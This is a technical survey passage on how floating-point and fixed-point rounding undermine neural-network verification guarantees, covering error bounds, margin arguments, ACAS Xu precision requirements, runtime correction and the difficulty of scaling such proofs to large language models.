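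Two of the steps that make QNNVerifier fast weaken its guarantee. It replaces smooth activation functions with tables that are accurate to 0.002, so the result applies to the deployed program only if that program uses the same tables. It also computes an interval for each neuron and adds it to the code as an assumption. According to the published workflow, it does this before switching to fixed-point operations. If rounding then pushes a value outside its interval, ESBMC discards that run without checking it. Widening each interval by a bound on the rounding error would prevent this.

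On ACAS Xu, Song and colleagues found QNNVerifier faster than Marabou, an SMT tool for networks over real numbers. More recent tests of program checkers are less encouraging. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 912 C programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They gave eight leading checkers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the checkers answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. The checkers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and supplying the code of functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference.

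One of the programs concerns the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The value drops because 1 + x is rounded up, which makes the denominator too large.

### Proofs that fail on the machine

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents techniques that efficiently find inputs for which two verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic give wrong guarantees because of floating-point error.

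How often real-number and exact verdicts disagree depends on the number format. Giacobbe and colleagues compared the two on 244 images. At 6 bits, the real-number verdict was wrong for 28 percent of them, mostly because the quantized network was vulnerable and the original was not. At 10 bits, it was wrong for 0.8 percent. In single precision, disagreements seem rare for ordinary networks. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 properties with known violations into C, the violations carried over for all but two.

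Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. It guarantees that no change smaller than ε to an image alters the predicted class. Murray found false guarantees for three ordinary single-precision networks, but only for ε between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. In half precision, they appeared for ε from 0.0004 to 0.009. At the usual ε values of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false guarantees.

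Murray then altered the networks so that very large numbers cancel inside them. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the digit classifier still got 98.33 percent of test images right. In single precision, the rounding errors remain after the large numbers cancel. At the usual settings, the search found false guarantees for between 0.25 and 7.9 percent of the altered networks' certified images. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones.

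### The order of additions

Exact encodings have a similar weakness, because they are exact only for the operations they describe. In floating point, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, adding 2^−24 to 1 twice gives 1, because each addition rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 2^−23, and the total is then 1 + 2^−23. The order on a real machine depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed at once.

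Outward rounding does not solve this. If the analyser adds the small numbers first, every step is exact and its interval contains only 1 + 2^−23. A machine that uses the other order returns 1, which lies outside the interval. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) prove that interval analysis contains the machine's result if it follows the machine's order and precision, and that it can fail otherwise. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on these details, and each of the eight verifiers they tested wrongly approved some of these networks.

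Fused operations cause another difference. A fused multiply-add computes x · y + z with a single rounding at the end. With four-bit significands, 1.25 · 1.25 rounds from 1.5625 to 1.5, so subtracting 1.5 gives 0. The fused version gives the exact result, 0.0625. Compilers may generate either version.

### What a solver found out about tensor cores

Tensor cores are the circuits in Nvidia's graphics processors that multiply small matrices, and Nvidia does not fully document how they round. In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated the rounding by writing formulas for two possible behaviours and using a solver to find inputs on which the results would differ. They then ran those inputs on three generations of processors (Volta, Turing and Ampere).

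On Volta and Turing, one operation adds four products of half-precision numbers to a running total. The products are exact because multiplying two 11-bit significands gives at most 22 bits, and single precision holds 24. The circuit then aligns all five terms with the largest one, drops the low-order bits that no longer fit, and adds the terms. It adjusts the exponent only at the end, so the order of the five terms does not matter.

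Valpey and colleagues showed that the tensor cores return 2 for 2 − 2^−40, because they drop the small term before the subtraction. Rounding towards zero would give 2 − 2^−23, so earlier researchers were not quite right to conclude that the circuit rounds towards zero. Valpey and colleagues also confirmed that the sum needs three extra bits on the left for carries, where earlier tests had found evidence for only two. The solver cvc5 took 73 seconds to find inputs that prove this. For the nine-term sums on Ampere, neither cvc5 nor Z3 found an answer in six hours.

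The model also showed that the newer of two algorithms that use tensor cores for single-precision results is not always more accurate. The newer algorithm does some of its additions outside the tensor cores to improve accuracy, but in less than five minutes, cvc5 found inputs for which it returns 1 when the exact result is 1 + 2^−23. The older algorithm returns the exact result for those inputs.

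### What a wider error bound can cover

A bit-exact model has to get all of these details right, but an error bound only has to be large enough, and a modest increase in the bound covers most of them.

The worst-case bound γ_n from the previous section covers every order of additions, because no product goes through more than n roundings. It also covers fused operations, since these round less often. Satire's bound is tighter but depends on the order of additions in the program it analyses, so it can fail if a library reorders the sum.

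The error bound for tensor cores uses a different constant. Let e be the ufp of the largest of the five terms. Aligning the other four terms loses less than 2^(e − 23) for each, and truncating the sum to 24 bits loses less than 2^(e − 20). The total error is therefore below 2^(e − 19), barring overflow and underflow. An analyser that has the ranges can add this amount for each operation.

Fixed-point code avoids most of the problem, as Szász and colleagues also point out. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, even if partial sums wrap around. But the order matters if the hardware saturates after every addition. With signed 8-bit integers, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, because the first sum stops at 127, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. A difference of that size exceeds any reasonable error bound, so the range analysis has to rule out saturation in every partial sum.

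Murray's remedy for the false guarantees also works by widening a bound. The original certifier compares the gap between the top score and each other score with L · ε, where L limits how fast that gap can change. Murray requires

gap > L · ε + D

where D bounds the effect of rounding on the gap, both at the image itself and at every input within ε of it. The new certifier rejects every guarantee that the search had refuted, and it takes only milliseconds per image. On all but one of the test networks it certifies nearly as many images as before. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is a separate Python program without such a proof. The theory also assumes rounding to nearest, so a network on tensor cores would need a larger D.

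Some properties can fail even when the numerical error is tiny. In the example above, the computed SoftSign is off by less than 10^−7, but it still sometimes decreases as its input increases. An error bound of δ can only show that it never decreases by more than 2δ. If a safety argument depends on it never decreasing at all, someone has to check the actual bit operations, which for a function of one single-precision number means trying all 2^32 inputs.

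## From a small error to an unchanged decision

An error bound on a classifier's scores also protects its decision, provided that the top score leads by enough.

### The margin argument

Let g_i be the original network's score for class i and ĝ_i the quantized network's score, with |ĝ_i − g_i| ≤ ε for every class. Suppose class c has the top score in the original and leads every other class j by more than 2ε. Then

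ĝ_c ≥ g_c − ε > g_j + ε ≥ ĝ_j

so c also has the top score in the quantized network. The lead must exceed 2ε because, in the worst case, the top score falls by ε while the runner-up rises by ε.

This lead is called the margin. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) uses it to study recourse, meaning a change to a person's data that would turn an unwanted decision into the desired one. In that paper, ε is the largest score error in a small region around the changed data. Shrinking the region can lower ε but never raise it, so the same margin can protect more decisions.

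Conversely, if the quantized network's top score exceeds the second-highest by more than 2ε, the original network picks the same class. A device can therefore check this margin to confirm that the two networks agree, without running the original.

Suppose the two outputs of the earlier six-neuron network are class scores. At the input (2, 0.5) they are 74.81 and −22.01, so the first class leads by 96.8. The permitted error of 0.02 on each score can reduce this lead by at most 0.04. Even an error of 48 on each score would not change the class.

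### Inputs near a decision boundary

Over the input box used earlier, with x₁ from 1.5 to 2.5 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the lead of c₁ is

c₁ − c₂ = 138.90 · x₁ − 66.53 · x₂ − 147.71

The two scores are equal along the decision boundary, a line that cuts off one corner of the box. Close to this line, at (1.5425, 1), the exact scores are −15.548 and −15.562. The lead of 0.014 is less than 0.04, so the margin argument gives no guarantee. Truncating the scores to six fractional bits makes them both −15.5625, so the class depends on how the program breaks ties.

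Reducing ε narrows the uncertain strip along the boundary but never removes it. The lead changes continuously with the input, so it must pass through zero between one class and the other. For any ε above zero, some inputs therefore have a lead smaller than 2ε.

With ε = 0.02, the strip covers about 0.005 percent of the box. If inputs were spread evenly, at most about one in 20,000 could change class. Real inputs may cluster near the boundary, so the share could be much larger.

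A device can receive only finitely many inputs, so if none of them lies on the boundary, some positive ε is small enough for all of them. Finding it means searching all these inputs for the smallest lead, which is difficult, and the resulting ε may be too small to be practical.

### Preserving the order instead of the scores

Ben Khalifa and Martel's 2025 method searches for the lowest precision at which the network still predicts the same class as the original. The user does not choose an error threshold or a list of formats. The method combines known error bounds for dot products with an optimization problem whose solution is the required precision. Ben Khalifa describes the resulting constraints as integer constraints.

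A hand calculation with the worst-case bound γ_n from the comparison of error bounds shows why this can save bits. In the last layer of the six-neuron network, each product goes through up to four roundings: one when the weight is stored, one in the multiplication and two in the additions. The error of a score is then at most γ₄ times the sum of the magnitudes of its terms. At (2, 0.5), these sums are 263.2 for c₁ and 31.5 for c₂, so the class is safe if

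γ₄ · (263.2 + 31.5) < 96.8

Floating-point numbers with five significant bits satisfy this condition, and four bits narrowly fail. Keeping the error of c₁ below 0.02 takes 16 bits. (Both figures assume that the layer's inputs are exact.)

The advantage disappears near the boundary. Preserving the class at (1.5425, 1) takes 17 bits, and each further halving of the lead adds about one more bit.

Ben Khalifa and Martel describe their guarantee as valid for all inputs, but it must exclude near-ties somehow, perhaps by requiring the winning class to have a minimum lead. Suppose class A wins whenever x₁ > 0.7 · x₂, and the quantized network stores 0.7 as 0.75. At (0.72, 1), class A wins in the original network and loses in the quantized one. Whenever quantization moves a boundary, the inputs between its old and new positions change class. The guarantee can still be static, meaning it does not depend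 on a set of test inputs. They report experiments in support of the method, but experiments cannot settle which inputs the guarantee covers.

### Finding the permitted error with Marabou

Bachiri derives the error threshold from safety properties. The test case is ACAS Xu, which uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One property, φ₆, requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

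The SMT-based verifier Marabou first checks that the original network has the property. It then checks the property again with an unknown perturbation γ added to the network's outputs:

ỹ = NN(x) + γ, where ‖γ‖ ≤ δ

Bachiri increases δ step by step to find the largest value for which the property still holds, and gives this value to Popinns as the permitted output error. So δ perturbs the outputs, not the inputs.

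The step from δ to a rounding-error threshold is valid because, if rounding moves the outputs by at most δ, the fixed-point network's outputs are among those Marabou has already checked. For a property like φ₆, this is the margin argument again. If δ limits each score separately, the largest safe δ is half the smallest lead over all inputs that the property covers.

The number of fractional bits follows from 2^−f ≤ δ. For the first network, Bachiri found these values:

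| Property | Largest δ found | Fractional bits |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁: with a distant, slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a limit | 4.0 | 2 |
| φ₂: in the same situation, that score is not the highest | violated | none |
| φ₃: with an intruder ahead and approaching, that score is not the lowest | 0.0010 | 10 |
| φ₄: the same with a slower intruder ahead and moving away | 0.0012 | 10 |
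| φ₅: with an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 0.0010 | 10 |
| φ₆: with an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 0.000001 | 20 |

The strictest property decides, so this network needs 20 bits. (The two bits for φ₁ result from taking the absolute value of a logarithm. A permitted error of 4 needs no fractional bits.)

Ben Khalifa reports 8 to 20 bits for the first nine networks. Bachiri's figures range from 6 to 20 bits across all 45. Six bits are enough for 24 networks, while seven networks need 14 or more. These requirements apply to the outputs, and the Popinns layer rules usually require more bits in earlier layers.

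Some of the largest figures may be unnecessary. Values such as 0.000001 and 0.00001 look like steps in the search, so the true maximum could be higher. If it is, using these values is safe but wastes bits.

### Violated properties

A property that the original network violates has no δ. Bachiri marks it "SAT", because the solver has found a counterexample, and takes the smallest δ among the remaining properties. The claim that the fixed-point network preserves all verified properties therefore does not cover the violated ones. This matters most for φ₂, which is marked as violated in all 36 networks it applies to.

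The thesis also tests some properties on networks to which they do not apply under its own definitions. Only φ₁ applies to the networks numbered 1,7 and 1,8, and keeping it requires no fractional bits in their outputs. Their requirements rise to 18 and 17 bits only because φ₂ also happens to hold for them with a very small δ.

### From δ to a working program

The argument is sound, but it depends on the error bound from Popinns. Marabou's check covers every input in the property's region, but Popinns uses sampled ranges, so the combined guarantee holds only for inputs whose values stay within those ranges.

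The original network's rounding error also has to fit within δ, because Marabou analyses the network in real arithmetic and Popinns measures error against the floating-point original. For a dot product with 50 terms in single precision, the worst-case relative error is about 0.000003. When δ is 0.000001, the original network's rounding error alone could exceed it.

The definition of δ allows several ways of measuring a perturbation. If δ limits the sum of the changes to all five scores, δ can equal the whole lead instead of half. Each score's error must then stay below δ/2 to keep the order, which takes one more bit than staying below δ.

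Bachiri ran Popinns only on the first network. The printed code leaves six fractional bits in the outputs, so truncation can introduce an error of almost 0.0156, which exceeds every δ in the table except the one for φ₁.

The code also applies ReLU to the network's outputs. The limit in φ₁ is about 3.99 in the network's normalized units, but the property still holds under a perturbation of 4.0088. The clear-of-conflict score must therefore be about −0.018 or lower for every input that φ₁ covers. ReLU sets this score and any other negative score to zero, so the program can no longer identify the lowest one.

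### Starting from a given format

Bachiri also applies the argument to networks whose format is already fixed. The method first bounds the distance ε between the fixed-point network and the same network computed with exact fractions. Z3 then checks whether the property holds for every output perturbation of up to ε.

The test network controls a simulated car and has two hidden layers of 80 neurons. With words of 19 to 21 bits, Z3 proved a property in 713 to 1,087 seconds. Direct integer or bit-vector encodings did not finish within 24 hours. With smaller words, the error bound ε was often too large to prove anything.

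One cause is that the definition of ε subtracts one network's output interval from the other's. The result is at least as wide as the output range even if the two networks always agree, as happens with x − x in interval arithmetic. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) subtracts zonotopes instead. If both zonotopes share the noise symbols of the input, most of the range cancels, leaving mainly the quantization error.

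*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* instead works backwards through the layers. For each layer, it computes a set of values that lead to acceptable outputs, then chooses the smallest bit width that keeps the layer's quantized values inside that set. This uses the shape of the acceptable region, whereas a single δ applies equally to harmful and harmless changes in the scores.

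### Checking answers at run time

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that some inputs will have leads too small to guarantee an unchanged decision, and they handle those inputs at run time. For each class c, their tool CoMPAQt computes d_c, the largest lead with which the quantized network picks c while the original picks another class. If the quantized network picks c with a lead above d_c, the original must also pick c. Otherwise, the device runs a more precise version of the network and, if necessary, the original.

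By the margin argument, d_c is at most 2ε. It can be much smaller because it counts only the leads at which the two networks disagree.

To find d_c, CoMPAQt solves a mixed-integer program that contains both networks and allows every input in the range from 0 to 1. An exact encoding of b-bit rounding would need b binary variables for each neuron, plus two for values outside the range. CoMPAQt instead lets a rounded value lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded one, which needs at most two binary variables per neuron. It also adds limits on the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other network. In one 16-bit test, these limits alone reduced the average d_c from 5.54 to 0.23.

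The approximations can only make d_c too large, which causes unnecessary reruns but no false assurances. The same applies when the solver reaches its 1.5-hour time limit, because it then returns a safe upper bound.

These are the results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons:

| Starting precision | Average d_c | Test answers certified | Test answers that agree without correction | Effective bits with correction |
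|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.85 | 13.95% | 98.66% | 14.60 |
| 12 bits | 0.16 | 90.98% | 99.91% | 13.34 |
| 16 bits | 0.012 | 99.42% | 99.99% | 16.14 |

"Effective bits" measures the total work of all the runs, assuming that the work per multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. An 8-bit run followed by a 12-bit run takes 64 + 144 = 208 units of work, as much as one run at 14.4 bits. Starting at 8 bits is a poor choice here because most inputs need a second run. Across the experiments, correction kept every answer the same as the original's and reduced the multiplication work by a factor of 3.8 on average.

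This measure leaves out memory. A device that stores the 8-, 12- and 16-bit versions along with the 32-bit original needs 68 bits per weight, more than twice as many as the original alone. The method therefore suits devices that are short of energy rather than memory.

The guarantee is also based on an original network that computes with real numbers, and the quantized network still sums its products in floating point. Rounding in these steps could matter when a lead is barely above d_c. Adding a small allowance to d_c would cover this rounding error.

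Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer a second mechanism for devices that cannot store the more precise versions. It trains up to four networks for the same task, quantizes them all and returns the first answer whose lead is large enough. This only guarantees that the answer matches the one from the floating-point version of the network that produced it. Separately trained networks can disagree, so an answer marked as consistent may still differ from the original network's.

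### One changed decision can affect the next

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also simulated collision avoidance with five smaller networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu. They ran 10,000 simulations of 300 seconds each, with one decision per second. With correction, the aircraft always followed the same path as with the floating-point networks, at an average of 9.76 effective bits. Because successive inputs are similar, the program uses the previous lead to choose a starting precision for each decision that is likely to be sufficient.

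Without correction, even the 16-bit networks produced an average path difference of 4,669 feet, compared with 72,104 feet for 8 bits and 1,295,527 feet, or 245 miles, for 4 bits. These figures are probably sums over the 300 time steps rather than distances between two aircraft, since neither could fly 245 miles in five minutes. The average distance would then be about 16 feet for 16 bits, 240 feet for 8 bits and 4,300 feet for 4 bits. A single changed decision alters the aircraft's position and therefore every later input, so the share of unchanged decisions on a test set does not show how far a controller will drift.

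### More bits can break a property

Giacobbe and colleagues found in 2020 that a property can hold at one precision, fail at a higher one and hold again at an even higher one. For example, suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by the weight 0.7, and the result must stay below 0.72. Rounding the weight to one fractional bit gives 0.5, which satisfies the property. Two or three bits give 0.75, which violates it, and four give 0.6875, which satisfies it again. Rounding can move the weight up or down, so a small error in one direction can violate the property when a larger error in the other direction does not.

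An exact proof for eight bits, such as one from a bit-vector encoding, therefore does not carry over to nine.

Combining an error bound with a margin avoids this problem. In the example, the margin is 0.02 and the rounding error with f fractional bits is at most 2^−(f + 1), so the property is guaranteed to hold with five or more fractional bits. The bound shrinks with every added bit, while the margin of the original network stays the same. The property also holds with four bits, but the bound is too large to prove it.

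This only works if the added fractional bits do not replace integer bits. In a fixed-length word they do, so a value can overflow. It also requires measuring the margin on the original network, because the quantized network's margin changes with the format.

### Boundaries that move unnoticed

In 2026 measurements on a small set of digit images, storing a network's weights in 8 bits moved its decision boundaries without changing the predicted label of any test image. On a grid laid over a two-dimensional slice of the input space, 43 percent of the cells touched by the original or the 8-bit network's boundary were touched by only one of the two. With 4-bit weights, this share rose to 97 percent, while the accuracy was still 97.3 percent.

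The grid figures make the boundary shifts look larger than they were, because a shift of one cell counts as much as a large one. But accuracy can stay nearly the same even when decisions change. On the image set CIFAR-10, 6-bit weights lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3 percent of decisions on held-out images. Some of these changes corrected earlier mistakes or replaced one wrong class with another, so they did not reduce accuracy. Among images with a small margin, 24.5 percent of decisions changed.

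## What limits the method on larger models

Ben Khalifa introduces Popinns with the example of Llama 2 70B, a language model whose trained weights fill a 140-gigabyte file. The model has about five million times as many parameters as the collision-avoidance network that Popinns converted. A tool could solve the constraints for a network that large, but the error bound would be useless because it grows exponentially with depth.

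### Counting the constraints

The slides list two constraints for each neuron in a fully connected layer, one on the weights and one on the inputs. They pair input i with neuron i, which cannot be right for a first layer with 5 inputs and 50 neurons. Every neuron uses every input, so each pair of input and neuron needs its own constraint, which makes 13,000 for the collision-avoidance network. The network also needs 305 constraints on the weights, 300 to link the layers and 10 to limit its inputs and outputs. The total is 13,615, about one per parameter.

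Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Take a transformer with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Suppose each block has four 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices for attention, and two feedforward matrices that expand the vector to 16,384 numbers and shrink it again. The model then has 6.4 billion weights, and the size of the constraint system depends on how many values share a format:

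| Separate formats for | Unknowns | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | over 6.4 billion | over 6.4 billion |
| Each neuron's weights, each input and each output (as in Popinns) | 3.5 million | 6.4 billion |
| The same, plus one helper unknown per matrix | 3.5 million | 4.7 million |
| The weights, inputs and outputs of each matrix as a whole | 576 | 576 |

The helper unknown represents the strictest requirement that any neuron places on the inputs. The tool then needs one constraint linking each neuron to the helper and one matching each input to the helper, instead of a constraint for every pair of neuron and input.

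Z3 solved the small network's constraints in 0.87 seconds. If its time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, 6.4 billion would take about five days, and at 100 bytes each they would fill more than 600 gigabytes of memory. A single backward pass would take seconds because it needs only an addition and a comparison per constraint. With one format per matrix, any solver would finish almost immediately, but every neuron in a matrix would get the format needed for its most demanding neuron.

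### How the required bits add up

The inputs of a fully connected layer need i_Ω + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 more fractional bits than its outputs. In a chain of L equal layers, these additions accumulate:

input bits = output bits + L · (i_Ω + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1)

If each layer has a width of 50 and a largest weight of 1, it adds 0 + 6 + 1 = 7 bits, so seven layers add 49. The collision-avoidance network would need 46 bits with the same largest weight, because its first layer has only five inputs. At a width of 4,096, each layer adds 13 bits if the largest weight is 1, but weights in wide layers are usually smaller. If they are random with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, the largest of the 16.8 million weights in a matrix is probably about 0.085. Then i_Ω is −3 and each layer adds 10 bits.

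The table shows how many fractional bits the network's inputs need if its outputs need six. The last row uses the depth of Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers according to *TTrace* (2025).

| Layers | Width 50, largest weight 1 | Width 4,096, largest weight 1 | Width 4,096, largest weight 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 19 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 45 | 36 |
| 7 | 55 | 97 | 76 |
| 126 | 888 | 1,644 | 1,266 |

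The real Llama would need more, since each of its layers contains several matrices in sequence.

A network with a width of 50 needs more than 32 bits by the fourth layer. If a sensor supplies 12 fractional bits and the user sets this as the input limit, the constraints are unsatisfiable even for a single layer. Adding zeros to exact readings, as described earlier, avoids this limit, but the hidden layers need almost as many bits. In the collision-avoidance network, with inputs and weights of at most 1, the first layer's inputs and weights would each need 52 fractional bits, so their products would have 104, too many for a 64-bit integer.

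The network may still run well with far fewer bits than the rule requires. For the wide layer with small random weights, the rule allows for input errors to grow 1,024-fold, including the factor of two reserved for errors in the weights. The magnitudes of a neuron's weights add up to only about 51, so errors of equal size in every input can grow at most about 51-fold. If the input errors are independent and average zero, the typical growth factor is √4,096 · 1/64 = 1. Over 126 such layers, ignoring the activation functions, the estimated error growth is 1,260 bits under the rule, 715 bits in the worst case and zero for independent errors.

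### Error bounds for language models

Floating-point analyses have the same problem. Mary's formula multiplies the error made in each layer by the condition numbers of all later layers. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for a whole transformer. The bound uses separate precisions for storing the matrices being multiplied, adding up the products, evaluating nonlinear functions and storing results between blocks.

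In a transformer, the attention part and the feedforward part each add their result to a running vector, the residual stream. Before each part, the network normalizes this vector, dividing it by a measure of its size, so an error of a given size matters less once the stream has grown. In the bound, step m multiplies earlier errors by up to

1 + χ / m^υ

where χ depends mainly on the sizes of the weights, and υ describes how fast the stream grows. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 96 such steps. With χ = 1, the factors multiply to 2^96 if the stream does not grow, to about 10 million if it grows with the square root of depth, and to 97 if it grows in proportion to depth. With χ = 10, the last figure becomes 3 × 10^13.

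Budzinskiy and colleagues compared single- and double-precision runs of GPT-2 XL on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. The weights make χ much larger than 1, and they call the resulting bound "practically vacuous". In a copy of the model with random weights, the error grew more slowly than the theory allows. In the trained model, it grew slowly but exponentially, whereas the theory had predicted polynomial growth. This may be because the theory assumes all blocks have weights of the same size.

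Multiplying the weights that feed into the residual stream by a constant left the relative error almost unchanged, unless the constant was large enough to change how the stream grew. Shrinking these weights therefore does not reliably reduce the relative error.

*TTrace* reports that relative errors in GPT and Llama models stay within a small multiple of the format's rounding error. These measurements cover only particular inputs, but they suggest that the huge bit counts come mostly from loose bounds.

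### Transformer parts without rules

Popinns has no rules for softmax, normalization or products of two computed values. Some of these are easy to derive.

Softmax turns attention scores into probabilities. Budzinskiy and colleagues calculate that if every score is off by at most e, a probability s changes by at most about 2s(1 − s) · e, which is never more than e/2. If scores and probabilities both have f fractional bits, errors in the scores therefore account for at most half of the error allowed in the probabilities. The other half can cover errors from computing the exponentials and dividing.

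Floating-point scores are riskier, because their absolute error grows with their size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, rounding a score near 100 can change it by 0.25. Two equal scores could then end up 0.5 apart, which would change their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.62 and 0.38.

To compute the scores, attention multiplies a "query" vector from one token by "key" vectors from that token and earlier ones. Both kinds of vector are computed, but the fully connected rule still works if the keys replace the weights and range analysis supplies the largest key entry. Attention then uses the probabilities to average a third set of vectors, the "values". For a text of a million tokens, the usual dot-product rule would add 20 bits here, most of them unnecessary. The probabilities add up to one, so errors in the values are averaged rather than added up, and an error of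 e in the scores changes the probabilities by at most e in total. Only the rounding errors in the individual probabilities add up over the whole text.

Normalization is the hardest part. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

y_i = x_i / √(mean of the squares + ε)

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that the rounding within RMSNorm itself is harmless. The danger is an error already present in x. If ε is 10^−5 and x is close to zero, the division can enlarge such an error 316-fold, which costs nine bits. Two normalizations in each of 32 blocks would cost 576 bits. Interval analysis usually cannot rule this case out, because if the interval of every entry contains zero, the whole vector might be zero. Budzinskiy and colleagues assume a lower limit on the size of the residual stream, but a guarantee would have to prove one.

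Adjé and colleagues have a rule for division that gives 1/y the same number of accurate bits as y, which can be one bit too many. For example, if y is 1.01, its reciprocal is about 0.99, which has a lower ufp but almost the same absolute error.

The existing rules cover the sums in the residual stream, provided the tool does not assume a carry at every addition. The usual approximation of GELU, a smooth activation that many transformers use in place of ReLU, has a slope of at most 8/7, so one extra fractional bit on its input is enough.

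Many language models also set scaling factors at run time, for example by dividing a vector by its largest entry before rounding it to eight bits, whereas Popinns fixes every format in advance. The error can still be bounded, but only by using the largest scale that the proved range allows. If that range extends to 1,000 and the largest entry in a particular vector is 4, the actual rounding step is about 0.03, but the proof must allow for a step of nearly 8.

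### What is the input range of a text?

An engineer can state the range of each sensor that feeds an aircraft controller. A language model's input is text, a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up each token's vector in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one.

The smallest box that contains every vector in the embedding table is a valid input range and is easy to compute. But almost none of its points correspond to a token, so the analysis has to cover inputs that can never occur. A small box around one token's vector probably contains no other token, so a proof for that box would not cover even a one-word change to the text.

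Normalization limits the range of values in a model. After RMSNorm without further scaling, no entry in a vector of 4,096 numbers can exceed √4,096 = 64, whatever the text. Together with the limits on softmax outputs, this gives finite ranges throughout the model. For most models, the problem is therefore that the ranges are loose, and overflow may be easier to rule out than a large error.

A bound on one run also covers only the next token, which the model adds to the text before running again. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a tiny numerical difference usually leaves the most likely token unchanged, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the text may then be completely different. The margin argument can guarantee each token separately if the error bound is small enough.

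### The reference also changes

Popinns uses the original floating-point network as its reference, but for a large language model, that network does not define a single result. The order of additions can depend on how many requests a server processes in one batch, so the same request can produce different tokens on different runs, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes.

Hardware adds further differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that modern Nvidia processors typically run "single-precision" matrix products in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to 10 bits after the binary point. TF32 is on unless users turn it off, and it makes the rounding error of each input up to 8,192 times as large as in true single precision.

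*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities on three Nvidia processors and Huawei's Ascend 910, with batches of 2 to 16 requests. Comparing probabilities is more informative than comparing the generated text, because probabilities can differ even when the chosen token is the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision can reduce the differences but does not guarantee identical results.

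An engineer who wants a guarantee therefore has to choose a reference computation first. Exact arithmetic on the stored weights is the cleanest choice because it does not depend on the processor or batch size. Each deployment then needs its own error bound, and the outputs of two deployments can differ by at most the sum of their bounds.

### The largest networks in verification

Verification tools already handle networks much larger than those that Popinns has converted, though they prove different properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools on 3,618 problems. The smallest network had about 100 parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGGNet16, had 138 million. The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark,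 which includes a vision transformer, had networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers could vary. The sentence classifier had 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers.

These are the sizes of the problems the tools were given, and a tool may fail to solve a problem within the time limit. The proofs also cover only restricted input regions, such as small changes to one image. The test of Scepter showed that range analysis alone can handle networks with millions of neurons.

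The competition does not settle questions of numerical error. Its organizers check each counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the input is valid but the output misses the required violation by at most 10^−4, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the counterexample does not count as proof that another tool was wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the contest reproducible but do not determine what is true extremely close to a boundary. The 10^−4 tolerance is 100 times the output error that Bachiri's strictest property permits.

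Some methods for proving robustness scale to larger models. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites LipNeXt, a 2026 paper on scaling such proofs to models with billions of parameters. LipNeXt relies on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a change in the input can alter the output.

Finding bounds that stay small over many layers is harder than writing the missing rules. Writing the rules is unlikely to remain the main obstacle, since Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, took two months to build with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

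### Which remedies help

Tighter upper limits on the values would barely help with depth, because in fully connected layers they affect only the weight formats. Replacing n times the largest weight with the sum of the weights' magnitudes reduces the bits required for a wide layer from ten to seven. A proved lower limit on the size of each vector before normalization could save more, up to nine bits per normalization in the example above.

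Wider accumulators reduce the new error that each dot product adds, but they don't reduce errors inherited from earlier layers, so they lower the starting point and leave the growth rate unchanged. Probabilistic bounds reduce the growth. Halving the ⌈log₂ n⌉ term would cut the wide layer's growth from ten bits to four, which still adds up to 504 bits over 126 layers. Getting close to the typical growth of zero bits requires assumptions about how errors in different neurons are related. Independence is hard to justify because those errors come partly from the same earlier roundings.

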